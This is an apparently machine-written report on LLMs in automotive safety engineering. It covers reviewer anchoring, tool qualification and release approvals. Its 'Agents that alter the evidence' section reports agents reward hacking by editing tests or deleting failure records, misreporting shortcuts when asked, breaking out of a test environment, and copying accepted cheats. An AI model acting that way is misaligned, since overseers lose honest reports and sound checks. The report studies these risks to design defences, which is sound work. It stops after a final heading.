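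Engineers should therefore record what they gave the tool, which assumptions they told it to accept and who answered each doubt. In the method behind Viger's tool, a doubt that nobody can answer stays in the safety case as a residual risk. If the team cannot show that the cruise control always sends correct requests, the person who decides whether to accept that risk should still be able to see the doubt.

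## How reviewing an AI draft changes what engineers find

When an LLM drafts a hazard list or a safety argument, the engineer reviews instead of writing. Automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily) and anchoring (being drawn towards the first answer you see, even if you know it may be wrong) could then affect what the engineer finds. Researchers have measured these effects mainly in doctors and programmers, so the evidence about safety engineers is indirect.

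### Code reviewers with a head start

The closest experiment concerns code review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them in three ways. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by ChatGPT (then running GPT-4), and the rest from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had compiled that last review themselves but told the developers it came from an AI.

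| Measure | From scratch | From ChatGPT's review | From the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the starting review | None | 42% on average | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

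Developers who started with ChatGPT's review, which identified 42% of the planted problems, ended up finding 50%, no more than developers who started without a review. They kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised and added few of the planted problems it had missed. One of the missed problems was a bug that made a program use base 8 when the user asked for hexadecimal (base 16).

The developers mostly looked in the places the AI's review had flagged. For one program, three developers working from scratch reported eight problems in places that no one else in their group had mentioned. Three who started from ChatGPT's review reported only three such problems. Projects use several reviewers partly because each notices different things, and they lose some of that benefit if everyone reads the same AI draft first.

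The experiment was small, with 24 reviews of each kind, and the differences in time were not statistically significant. GPT-4 is also several generations old. A current model would probably find more, and the last column suggests that developers would keep what it found. But they would not necessarily search harder for the problems it missed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (October 2026) still relies on this experiment for its warning against trusting AI reviews too much.

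The developers might have done better by searching first and adding ChatGPT's findings afterwards. If they and ChatGPT missed problems independently, the merged review would have contained 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50, or 71% of the planted problems. The true figure would probably be lower, because some problems are hard for anyone to find. But people and LLMs seem to notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT found 10% of the issues that people had raised in 240 code changes, but about 40% of its additional comments pointed to real problems.

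Reviewers can still be careful with AI output. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reviewing code. People had written all of it, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code, and scanned them about as closely as the rest. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found. The label also showed only who had supposedly written the code, whereas an AI review shows where the problems are. An AI hazard list is more like the review, since it directs the engineer to some dangers and leaves out others.

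### When the AI is wrong

Medical researchers have tested the effect of AI mistakes more directly. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%.

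All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Consulting the AI was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% did so. The training did not prevent the harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task more like approving a document. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. In one, the AI had mistaken a dangerous complication of diabetes in a child for a stomach bug. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. Medical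 Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

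Programmers and security analysts already know the danger of relying too much on AI. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time. Security analysts in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on AI as a greater concern than invented output. But a reviewer who knows that a tool misses things still doesn't know what it missed in a particular review. One respondent in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) worried that reviewers would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

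These medical experiments planted errors at high rates, so they show how people respond to bad advice, not how often they would get it. AI can help when its advice is mostly good. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with AI and 37.2% without it. The AI rarely turned a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the doctors lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

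### Does it matter who goes first?

Only one of these medical trials varied the order of work. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 US physicians work through difficult cases with a customised GPT-4. One group saw the AI's assessment first, while the other wrote its own before consulting the AI. The AI-first group scored 85%. The other group scored 75% before consulting the AI and 82% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance.

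The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. This is evidence against a rule that people should always go first. However, the AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who relied on it were usually relying on a better answer than their own. The physicians also had to give three possible diagnoses for a case that was already written up. An engineer searching for hazards has no fixed number to find and may have to question the description itself.

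The AI in the trial also anchored on the physicians' answers, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases where it could see those answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% where it could not. An engineer who pastes a finished hazard list into an LLM and asks what is missing may therefore get back a variation on the same list.

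Showing people the evidence before an AI's answer does not necessarily make them better at checking claims later. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports a study in which 552 US adults practised judging health claims. One group saw the AI's answer first and another saw the evidence first. About eight days later, the evidence-first group was no better than the answer-first group at judging new claims without AI.

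### Errors that leave no text behind

The review *For the record* reports that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot.

The clearest measurements of this difficulty come from tests of LLMs. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from some clinical notes and added or altered facts in others, then asked LLMs to score each note against an intact version. The LLMs gave the faulty note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when facts had been removed. Chance would give 50%.

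People may catch omissions about as often as plain errors, as physicians did in a planted-error study that Fox and colleagues cite. But those physicians were checking for facts that somebody had already established. In a hazard analysis, the missing fact may never have occurred to anyone, and the engineer has to think of it while reading somebody else's list.

### The Competence Shadow

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) turns these concerns into a mathematical model of safety analysis. The "shadow" is the hazards an engineer fails to consider because of what the AI has written. Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a number for the share of the engineer's ability that remains.

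| Mechanism | How it could affect the motor controller analysis | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The AI's list covers component faults, so the engineer thinks about components and forgets the cruise control. | 0.8 |
| Attention | The engineer spends most of the time checking the AI's entries. | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The engineer thinks of a hazard that is not on the list, doubts it and drops it. | 0.7 |
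| Time | A manager shortens the analysis because the draft took minutes. | 0.6 |

The first three multiply to a = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. The time factor is g = 0.6. Siddique also assumes that an analyst working alone finds 85% of all hazards (q_h = 0.85) and that the AI finds 65% (q_AI = 0.65). He then calculates the share they would find together under four ways of working.

**AI first.** The AI drafts the analysis and k people review it. They keep everything the AI got right and look for the rest with reduced ability:

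share found = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − a × g × q_h)^k]

With one reviewer, this gives 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68.

**Independent analyses, merged.** The analysts and the AI work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst combines them. Siddique assumes that r × s = 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of hazards lie in a blind spot that everyone shares:

share found = 1 − r × s − (1 − r) × (1 − q_h)^k × (1 − q_AI)

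With three analysts, this gives 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88.

**AI for clerical tasks only.** People do all the safety reasoning, while the AI formats documents and looks up standards. Some loss occurs if a task that seemed clerical turns out to need judgement, with probability e = 0.03 and an effect on a share d = 0.5 of the hazards:

share found = q_h × (1 − e × d) = 0.85 × 0.985 = 0.84

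**Human first.** An analyst finishes a first analysis and then asks the AI for gaps. The analyst accepts a share t = 0.7 of the AI's valid suggestions, and seeing the analyst's work narrows the AI's own search by v = 0.3:

share found = q_h + (1 − q_h) × t × (1 − v) × q_AI = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

On these figures, putting the AI first would make the analysis much worse than using no AI at all. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that people and AI miss hazards independently. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, they both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so even a mediocre AI adds a lot. With Siddique's values for the analyst and the AI, the same calculation would give 0.95. The disagreement is therefore about how much the draft reduces the reviewer's ability to find the hazards it omits.

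### Recalculating the results

Siddique chose plausible values rather than measuring them, and says so, but argues that the main conclusions hold for a wide range of values. However, some of the paper's comparisons do not hold even with its own numbers.

Siddique gives a threshold for the AI's ability above which working AI-first does no harm:

threshold = q_h × (1 − a × g) / (1 − a × g × q_h)

According to the paper, the AI can safely go first if it finds at least 74% of hazards, but the formula gives a threshold of 0.85 × 0.8992 / 0.9143, or about 84%. With an AI that found 74%, the AI-first result would be only 76%. By this formula, the AI has to be nearly as good as the analyst.

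Comparing AI first (0.68) with merged analyses (0.88) is also unfair, because AI first uses one person and merged analyses use three. With three reviewers, AI first rises to 0.73. Under the same assumptions, three people who merge their analyses without AI reach 0.878, and adding the AI raises this to 0.879. Almost all of the advantage over a single analyst comes from the extra people.

With one analyst, the formula for merged analyses gives 0.843, slightly less than the 0.85 that the analyst finds alone. This is impossible because a merged list includes everything on the analyst's own list. The error arises because the formula adds the shared blind spot to the analyst's ordinary misses. If the 12 hazards in every 100 in the shared blind spot are among the 15 that the analyst misses, only three others remain. The AI would find about two of them, which raises the merged result to 0.87. The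 human-first formula omits the shared blind spot, so its small lead over merged analyses is not evidence that the human-first approach finds more hazards.

The human-first result also depends on the analyst having enough time. Siddique describes time pressure as applying to the analyst's first phase, but the formula leaves it out. The next table shows one analyst with either the full time or 60% of it in every case.

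| Way of working, one analyst | Full time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AI first | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Independent, merged | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| AI for clerical tasks only | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Human first | 0.90 | 0.67 |

In the right-hand column, human first is no better than AI first. A company that adopts the recommended order but also cuts the schedule could lose the whole benefit. The real drop is probably smaller than the calculated one, because the formulas assume that engineers find 60% of the hazards in 60% of the time, and they are likely to find the obvious ones early.

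The same objection applies to the attention factor, which accounts for most of the drop in the AI-first result. With full time, it lowers that result from 0.89 to 0.72. Engineers who spend 30% of their effort searching may well find more than 30% of what a full search would find. For AI first to match an analyst working alone for the full time, the reviewer would have to keep about 67% of the ability to find what the AI missed, instead of the assumed 16.8%.

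Tufano and colleagues' experiment allows a rough check. ChatGPT's review missed 58% of the planted problems. Developers who had the review found about 14% of those missed problems (8 of the 58 percentage points), while developers without it found 50% of all the planted problems, which gives a ratio of 0.28. With this value and full time, AI first would reach 0.73 instead of 0.70, still far below 0.85. The estimate mixes an average with medians. The problems that ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people, which would make the loss look larger than it was. But the estimate suggests that the effect is substantial, at least for reviewers who search code for problems.

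The order of work therefore still matters, although the effect sizes in Siddique's paper are guesses. It matters most when the AI is weaker than the engineer and when the task is an open search. If the AI is clearly better, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues, Siddique's formula also predicts that letting it go first does no harm.

### Where the saved time comes from

An engineer who receives an AI draft has to check what it contains and search for what it lacks. Checking is finished when every entry has been ticked off. The search has no such end point, and an afternoon of it may produce nothing, so it is easier to drop when time is short.

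Siddique gives the example of a manager who cuts an analysis from 40 hours to 24. Under the paper's assumption about attention, the engineer would have spent 28 of the 40 hours checking the AI's list and 12 searching. The formula shrinks both by the same proportion, which leaves about seven hours for the search. But the list is as long as before, so checking every entry would still take 28 hours, leaving no time to search. The finished table would look much the same either way, so the manager may conclude that the shorter schedule worked and cut it again.

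The time savings that justify such cuts may not exist. The developers who started from an AI review saved no time, even when the review was complete, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. Reviewers may still prefer to start from AI output. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the company WirelessCar who tried two review tools mostly preferred the one that gave its review upfront, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how much was at stake.

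The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. In a hazard analysis, accepting a row takes one click, but rejecting it may require an explanation, and adding a new one may reopen the design.

A project can protect the engineers' own search for hazards by scheduling it separately, before they see the AI's draft, and by not counting any drafting time as saved until that search is done. The LLM should receive the system description but not the engineers' list, so its search stays independent too. When the team merges the lists, it should record who found each hazard. Siddique points out that two identical tables can come from very different work and recommends that independent assessors ask which way of working produced each part.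 An assessor who learns that every hazard in the motor controller analysis came from the AI would have good reason to ask how long anyone searched for others.

### Measuring the effect on safety engineers

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* left how engineers validate AI-generated hazard analyses to future work. Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse a system under each way of working. Researchers could pick a system with no published analysis and have a panel of experts compile the best hazard list they can. They would then prepare an AI draft that lacks, say, 20 of those hazards and contains a few false ones.

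They would assign engineers at random to work without AI, to start from the draft, or to search first and see the draft later. Within each group, half would get the full time and half 60% of it. Every group would need the same number of people and the same paid hours, including time spent merging lists. Otherwise, the comparison would repeat the flaw in Siddique's table.

The main result would be the share of the 20 missing hazards that each group finds. Dividing the share for engineers who started from the draft by the share for those without AI would measure the factor that Siddique had to assume. Screen recordings would show how the engineers split their time between checking and searching, and earlier versions of their lists would show which hazards they wrote down and later removed.

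Security researchers have proposed similar experiments. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* suggests having senior and junior analysts sort security alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a plan to test how developers repair vulnerabilities with AI help. Hidden tests would check whether each patch removes the flaw or only passes the tests the developer can see. The researchers expect AI to make the repairs faster but less secure.

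A company can test its own reviewers without waiting for these results. It can remove five known hazards from an AI draft, give the draft to its usual reviewers and count how many of the five they find. Someone has to restore any hazards the reviewers miss before anyone uses the list.

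## Automated checks and tool qualification

Programs can remove many errors from an AI draft before an engineer reads it, which should leave the engineer more time to look for what is missing. Each kind of check finds different errors. The examples in this table are invented.

| Check | Error it catches | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format rules | A requirement to cut the torque "in a timely manner" | A requirement to cut it within 200 milliseconds when the car needs 100 |
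| Recomputation | S3, E3 and C3 with the grade ASIL B instead of C | A controllability rating of C1 that should be C3 |
| Citation matching | A standard that does not exist | A real standard that does not support the claim |
| Repeated runs | A rating that changes from run to run | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Second model | A mistake only the first model makes | A mistake both models make |
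| Logs | A change of model version halfway through an analysis | A wrong answer from the right version |

The STPA tool that Tetteh and colleagues built runs eight checks on a finished analysis. One rejects vague words such as "adequate", and another compares the standards in the text with a reference list. The checks always give the same result for the same input, but an LLM can pass some of them without getting the content right. When Claude Opus 4.8 used the tool, all 156 safety constraints it wrote had a measurable condition. The check for measurable conditions does not show where the numbers came from, and requiring a number may lead the model to invent one.

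Some parts of an analysis don't need an LLM. *Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI in Automotive System Engineering* (2026) recommends using ordinary algorithms, without an LLM agent, wherever they work well. A program should look up the ASIL, add up the attack feasibility points and list the requirements that have no test. The paper also recommends checking LLM output against conditions that every correct answer must meet. For example, every component in a hazard list must appear in the system description, though a list that meets this condition may still be bad.

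Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, points out a gap between a safety requirement and what such a program can check, even when the program works perfectly. The motor controller's requirement is that the car must not accelerate dangerously by itself, but a program can only check a precise version of this, such as a limit on the size and duration of the acceleration. If somebody sets that limit too high, the program will correctly report that a dangerous car meets it.

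### Why two models can make the same mistake

If an LLM rates controllability C1 in four runs and C3 in a fifth, an engineer knows that the rating is unstable. Five identical ratings are less informative, because they could all be wrong. Tetteh and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash three times on the same system, with a different random seed each time, and got 128 unsafe control actions in every run. The matching counts are evidence of consistency, but they don't show that the analysis was accurate.

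Majority voting suits ratings better than hazard lists. A hazard that appears in only one of five runs may be the one the engineers overlooked, and a majority vote would delete it. Tetteh and colleagues' tool instead shows the engineer where models disagree.

A second model helps most when its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose three models each get 10% of ratings wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on 2.8% of ratings. But if all three are wrong on the same 6% of ratings and only their remaining errors are independent, the figure is 6.5%, so voting removes only about a third of the errors.

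Real models do share errors. Tan cites a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models and found that the larger, more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. The models in a safety project have much of their training text in common, and they may also receive the same faulty input, such as a description that assumes all torque requests are correct.

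Engineers can reduce this overlap by giving the second model the original documents instead of the first model's draft. They can also plant known errors and count how many the second model finds. Without such a test, they cannot tell how far to rely on its agreement.

### What a log can prove

If someone finds an error in a hazard list two years later, the team needs to know which other documents came from the same model and prompt. NASA therefore recommends version control for models, prompts, retrieval settings and test data. Tetteh and colleagues' tool records the model, settings and exact command for every run, and logs every LLM call.

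By default, the log contains only hashes of the prompts and responses, to protect confidential designs. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and a changed text almost certainly gives a different code. An investigator can use the hash to check that a copy of a prompt matches the original, but cannot recover a lost prompt from the hash. A carmaker that expects to answer questions about a car ten years after its release should keep the full prompts and responses in restricted storage.

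The record also doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the run. The company that hosts a model can withdraw or change it without notice, and some companies ignore the random seed.

### A hazard analysis of the AI tool

An AI tool that analyses hazards can contribute to an accident if its analysis is wrong. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) used STPA to study this danger in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* and found risks in both the tool's behaviour and the way engineers interact with it. Tetteh and colleagues turned the results of such an analysis into program code.

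One analysis treated the LLM, the automated checks, the voting program, the export gate and the engineer as controllers, and examined when commands such as "flag validation errors" or "distribute the report" could be unsafe. It produced eight constraints.

| What could go wrong | Constraint on the tool |
|---|---|
| Nobody can find out what the LLM received and returned. | Log every call. |
| Nobody can repeat the analysis. | Record the inputs and settings of every run. |
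| The model changes between runs without anyone noticing. | Record the exact version. |
| The log exposes confidential details. | Store hashes unless the engineer chooses otherwise. |
| The rules in the prompt change between runs. | Record a hash of the rules. |
| Models seem to disagree because they use different names for the same thing. | Compare meanings instead of exact words. |
| Somebody sends out a report that failed its checks. | Block the export until the checks pass. |
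| A tampered system description contains hidden instructions to the LLM. | Treat the description as data and report any instructions in it. |

The export gate blocks only the PDF and the email, so engineers can still read a faulty analysis and repair it. They can also open the gate by giving a written reason. The tool accepts any text, even just "deadline", but it records the reason, so an auditor could find it later.

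The evidence for the eight constraints is weaker than it first appears, because the prompt already contained all eight in both tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 identified them first for the tool itself and then for a code-review assistant whose description mentions neither logs nor version records. Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the constraints follow from the design of such tools. The models did apply the constraints selectively, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mentioned none when they analysed three hardware systems with the same prompt.

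A run with no rules in the prompt is better evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still raised six of the eight concerns about the tool, though the average over three runs was 4.7. The researchers counted the concerns by keyword search, and no practising safety engineers have independently scored the analyses. Stronger rules had earlier seemed to produce more of the eight concerns, but the paper reports that this effect disappeared when the team repeated the experiment under controlled settings.

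Adding the eight constraints to the prompt did not measurably improve the answers to the 20 provocative requests, whereas adding the 21 specific rules on how to write an analysis did. This is unsurprising, because an LLM cannot keep its own log or block an email by following an instruction; other code has to do both.

### Deciding how much checking a task needs

In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of LLMs in safety engineering by the LLM's autonomy, the impact of its work and the observability of the resulting artefact. They warn against both rejecting useful tools without good reason and relying on them too much.

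These three properties help separate tasks that look alike. An LLM that reformats release notes has little autonomy, and anyone who compares the old and new versions can see a mistake. An LLM that drafts a hazard list may have no more autonomy, but a missing hazard could kill somebody, and nothing in the list shows that it is missing. If an agent also writes the resulting requirements into the project's files, the error can spread before anyone reads the list.

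### Tool confidence under ISO 26262

Carmakers had to decide how far to trust software tools long before LLMs existed. A faulty compiler, for example, can put an error into a correct program. ISO 26262 therefore includes a procedure called tool qualification, in which developers show that they can trust a tool for a particular use.

Engineers first determine the tool impact (TI). The impact is TI2 if a malfunction could introduce an error into a safety-related product or let one go undetected, and TI1 otherwise. They then rate their confidence that the project would prevent or detect the malfunction. As Siemens explains, this tool error detection (TD) rating is TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else. Together the two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL).

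| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no further qualification. The level depends on both the tool and the checks around it, so the same LLM can be TCL1 in one project and TCL3 in another.

An LLM that drafts the hazard list for the motor controller has impact TI2, because it could leave out a hazard. The rest of its rating depends on how much credit the project gives to human review. This table shows one reasonable rating for each of three ways of working.

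| How engineers use the LLM | Would they notice a missing hazard? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They read the LLM's list and approve it. | Probably not, since nothing points to it. | TD3, TCL3 |
| They search for a limited time, then merge their list with the LLM's. | Often, if they searched well. | TD2, TCL2 |
| They complete a full analysis, and the LLM only suggests additions. | Yes, as reliably as they would without the LLM. | TD1, TCL1 |

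A project could also write "an engineer reviews all output" beside the first way of working, claim TD1 and avoid qualification. The standard doesn't define "high" and "medium" confidence as percentages, so an assessor may find the claim hard to dispute. But in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from ChatGPT's review found only about 14% of the problems it had missed. At that rate, reviewers would find one or two of ten missing hazards, too few to justify the high confidence that TD1 requires.

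LHP, an engineering consultancy, advises companies to determine the tool confidence level (TCL) for each AI workflow instead of assuming TCL1. The detection rating a company claims should be based on a test of its own reviewers.

### Qualifying an LLM

ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3. A project can point to past experience with the tool, assess how its maker developed it, test it, or show that the maker followed a safety standard. Past experience with an AI tool is weak evidence if the model behind it has changed since, and a carmaker usually can't inspect how an AI company develops its models.

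Tan gives the usual rule of thumb that if a tool makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred error-free trials would therefore support an error rate below 1%, and 3,000 would support one below 0.1%. The result holds only for the tested version on similar tasks, so a new model requires new trials. Each trial also needs a known correct answer, which engineers can supply for an ASIL lookup but not for whether a hazard list is complete.

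Many projects will find it easier to check the tool's output than to qualify the tool. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* suggests testing the output or comparing it with that of a different tool, and says that the next edition of IEC 61508 may make this option more explicit. Slotosch's *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (2025) proposes classifying every AI tool in a car project and checking its work with established methods such as static analysis, which searches code for faults without running it. These methods work better for code than for a hazard list, which can't be compiled or run. Comparing the output of two tools is also less useful if both are LLMs.

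The same reservation applies to the "Human-over-AI-over-AI" arrangement that Di Miscio and Saracino want at NVIDIA. They are starting with an AI reviewer and want to add AI that writes the requirements, with a human overseeing both. The AI reviewer should get credit in the classification only for errors it has been shown to find in the other AI's work.

### Aircraft and general industrial standards

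Aircraft software has a separate standard for tool qualification, DO-330. The required level of qualification depends on how the tool could affect the software and how critical that software is. A project must qualify any tool that replaces or automates a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. Human review can therefore remove the need for qualification here too, and the quality of that review matters just as much.

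IEC 61508 sorts tools into classes T1 to T3. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can put errors into the running software, while a T2 tool, such as a test program, can fail to reveal them. T1 tools do not contribute to the software, and the standard's examples include text editors and requirements tools that generate no code. Read literally, the standard could place an LLM that drafts requirements in T1 alongside text editors, even though the LLM can leave out a hazard. *Tool qualification*, by itemis, recommends first looking at a tool's real influence on safety, then detecting as many errors as possible in the development process and qualifying the tool only for those that remain.

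ISO and IEC are developing rules specifically for AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report that offers only guidance, but its follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. Part 1 covers AI that engineers use to design, develop and verify safety functions, as well as AI inside those functions, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Its published scope does not specify how much credit a project may give to human review. Part 3 contains examples, and voting on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

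### Assessing the workflow

Tan proposes deciding, for each step of a workflow, whether AI should take part, what evidence its work needs, and what happens if that evidence is missing. For example, a program might accept an AI-generated drawing after checking its dimensions, while an engineer must accept an AI-written report. Some steps use established software or no AI at all.

Tan tried this on a 17-step analysis of an aircraft wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. An LLM wrote the program that draws the part, and the result passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Established software then calculated the stresses, which looked acceptable, but there was too little evidence that the results would stay the same if the software divided the part into smaller pieces. The affected criteria therefore went to an engineer instead of passing, under rules Tan had set in advance.

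The rule was useful because a tired reviewer might have accepted those favourable numbers. But this was one case, run by the method's designer, and Tan does not claim it shows that the whole workflow is dependable. Each step's guarantee also assumes that the step received valid input.

### Agents that alter the evidence

A check is of little use if the AI system can change it. An LLM that only returns text cannot change a check, but an agent may have access to the project's files. If a carmaker tells an agent to make all the torque tests pass, the agent could repair the software, but it could also raise the limit in the test or delete the record of a failed run. In each case, the final report would show no failures.

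AI agents do take such shortcuts. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often it happens in 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table adds several rates from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

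| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best models cheat rarely, but even a rate of 0.8% means about eight cases per 1,000 tasks, and a large project may give an agent thousands of tasks. These scenarios cover other work, so the rate in safety engineering could be higher or lower. Rates for the three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an unrecorded switch between models from the same supplier could greatly change the risk of cheating.

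Asking the agent afterwards is not a reliable check. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in a British government test took forbidden shortcuts and, when asked, said this was wrong less than half the time. The AI Security Institute, which ran the test, regards its counts as lower bounds because the LLM that monitored the agents may have missed some cases.

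Agents may keep cheating after a reviewer rejects a cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with over 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When the agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else do it. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated. A project should therefore remove rejected cheats from the records agents read and keep them in a log for people.

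Engineers can prevent much of this with access rights. The agent can edit a working copy of the software, can read but not change the approved requirements and some of the tests, and cannot see the other tests. Hidden answers need protection too. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security evaluation.

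A separate service should run the final tests and write the log to storage that the agent cannot change. Hashes don't protect the log if the agent can edit both, because it can change the log and compute new hashes to match.

These restrictions also stop the agent from fixing a test that is wrong. It has to report the problem and propose a correction, and an engineer then has to find out whether the fault is in the test or the car.

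## Approvals reserved for a named person

Even when the tests and access rights work well, somebody has to decide whether the motor controller may go into cars. Many industries have rules about who makes such decisions. Most of these rules are older than LLMs and do not mention AI, but they often require the decision-maker to hold a role that an AI system cannot, such as registered clinician or government official.

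### A signature before production

ISO 26262 requires a release for production, the formal permission to start making a safety-related product. Applied FuSa's *Release for Production* (2026), a podcast episode for functional safety engineers, paraphrases the standard's five requirements. The safety case must be closed, the reports of the independent reviews must be available, and there must be enough evidence that the product is safe. The release document must include the names and signatures of everyone responsible, the product's version and configuration, and the date. The company must also record exactly which hardware, software and calibration data it released.

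None of the five requirements sets a qualification for the person who signs. The podcast recommends that the functional safety manager sign, because all the safety work comes together under that role. Eclipse S-CORE lets its safety manager recommend a release but not approve one. The safety manager probably knows the evidence best, but would be approving a safety case they had spent months working to close.

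The podcast describes the release document as a two-page summary and suggests bringing a prepared copy to the final assessment, so that the responsible people can sign as soon as the product passes. This is efficient but leaves them little time to reconsider. If an LLM wrote the summary, they may be approving the product based on two pages that none of them wrote.

A release for production is also not permission to put a car on the road. A supplier can release and deliver a motor controller, but the carmaker must still show that the safety measures work in the complete vehicle.

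### The risk that only one official can accept

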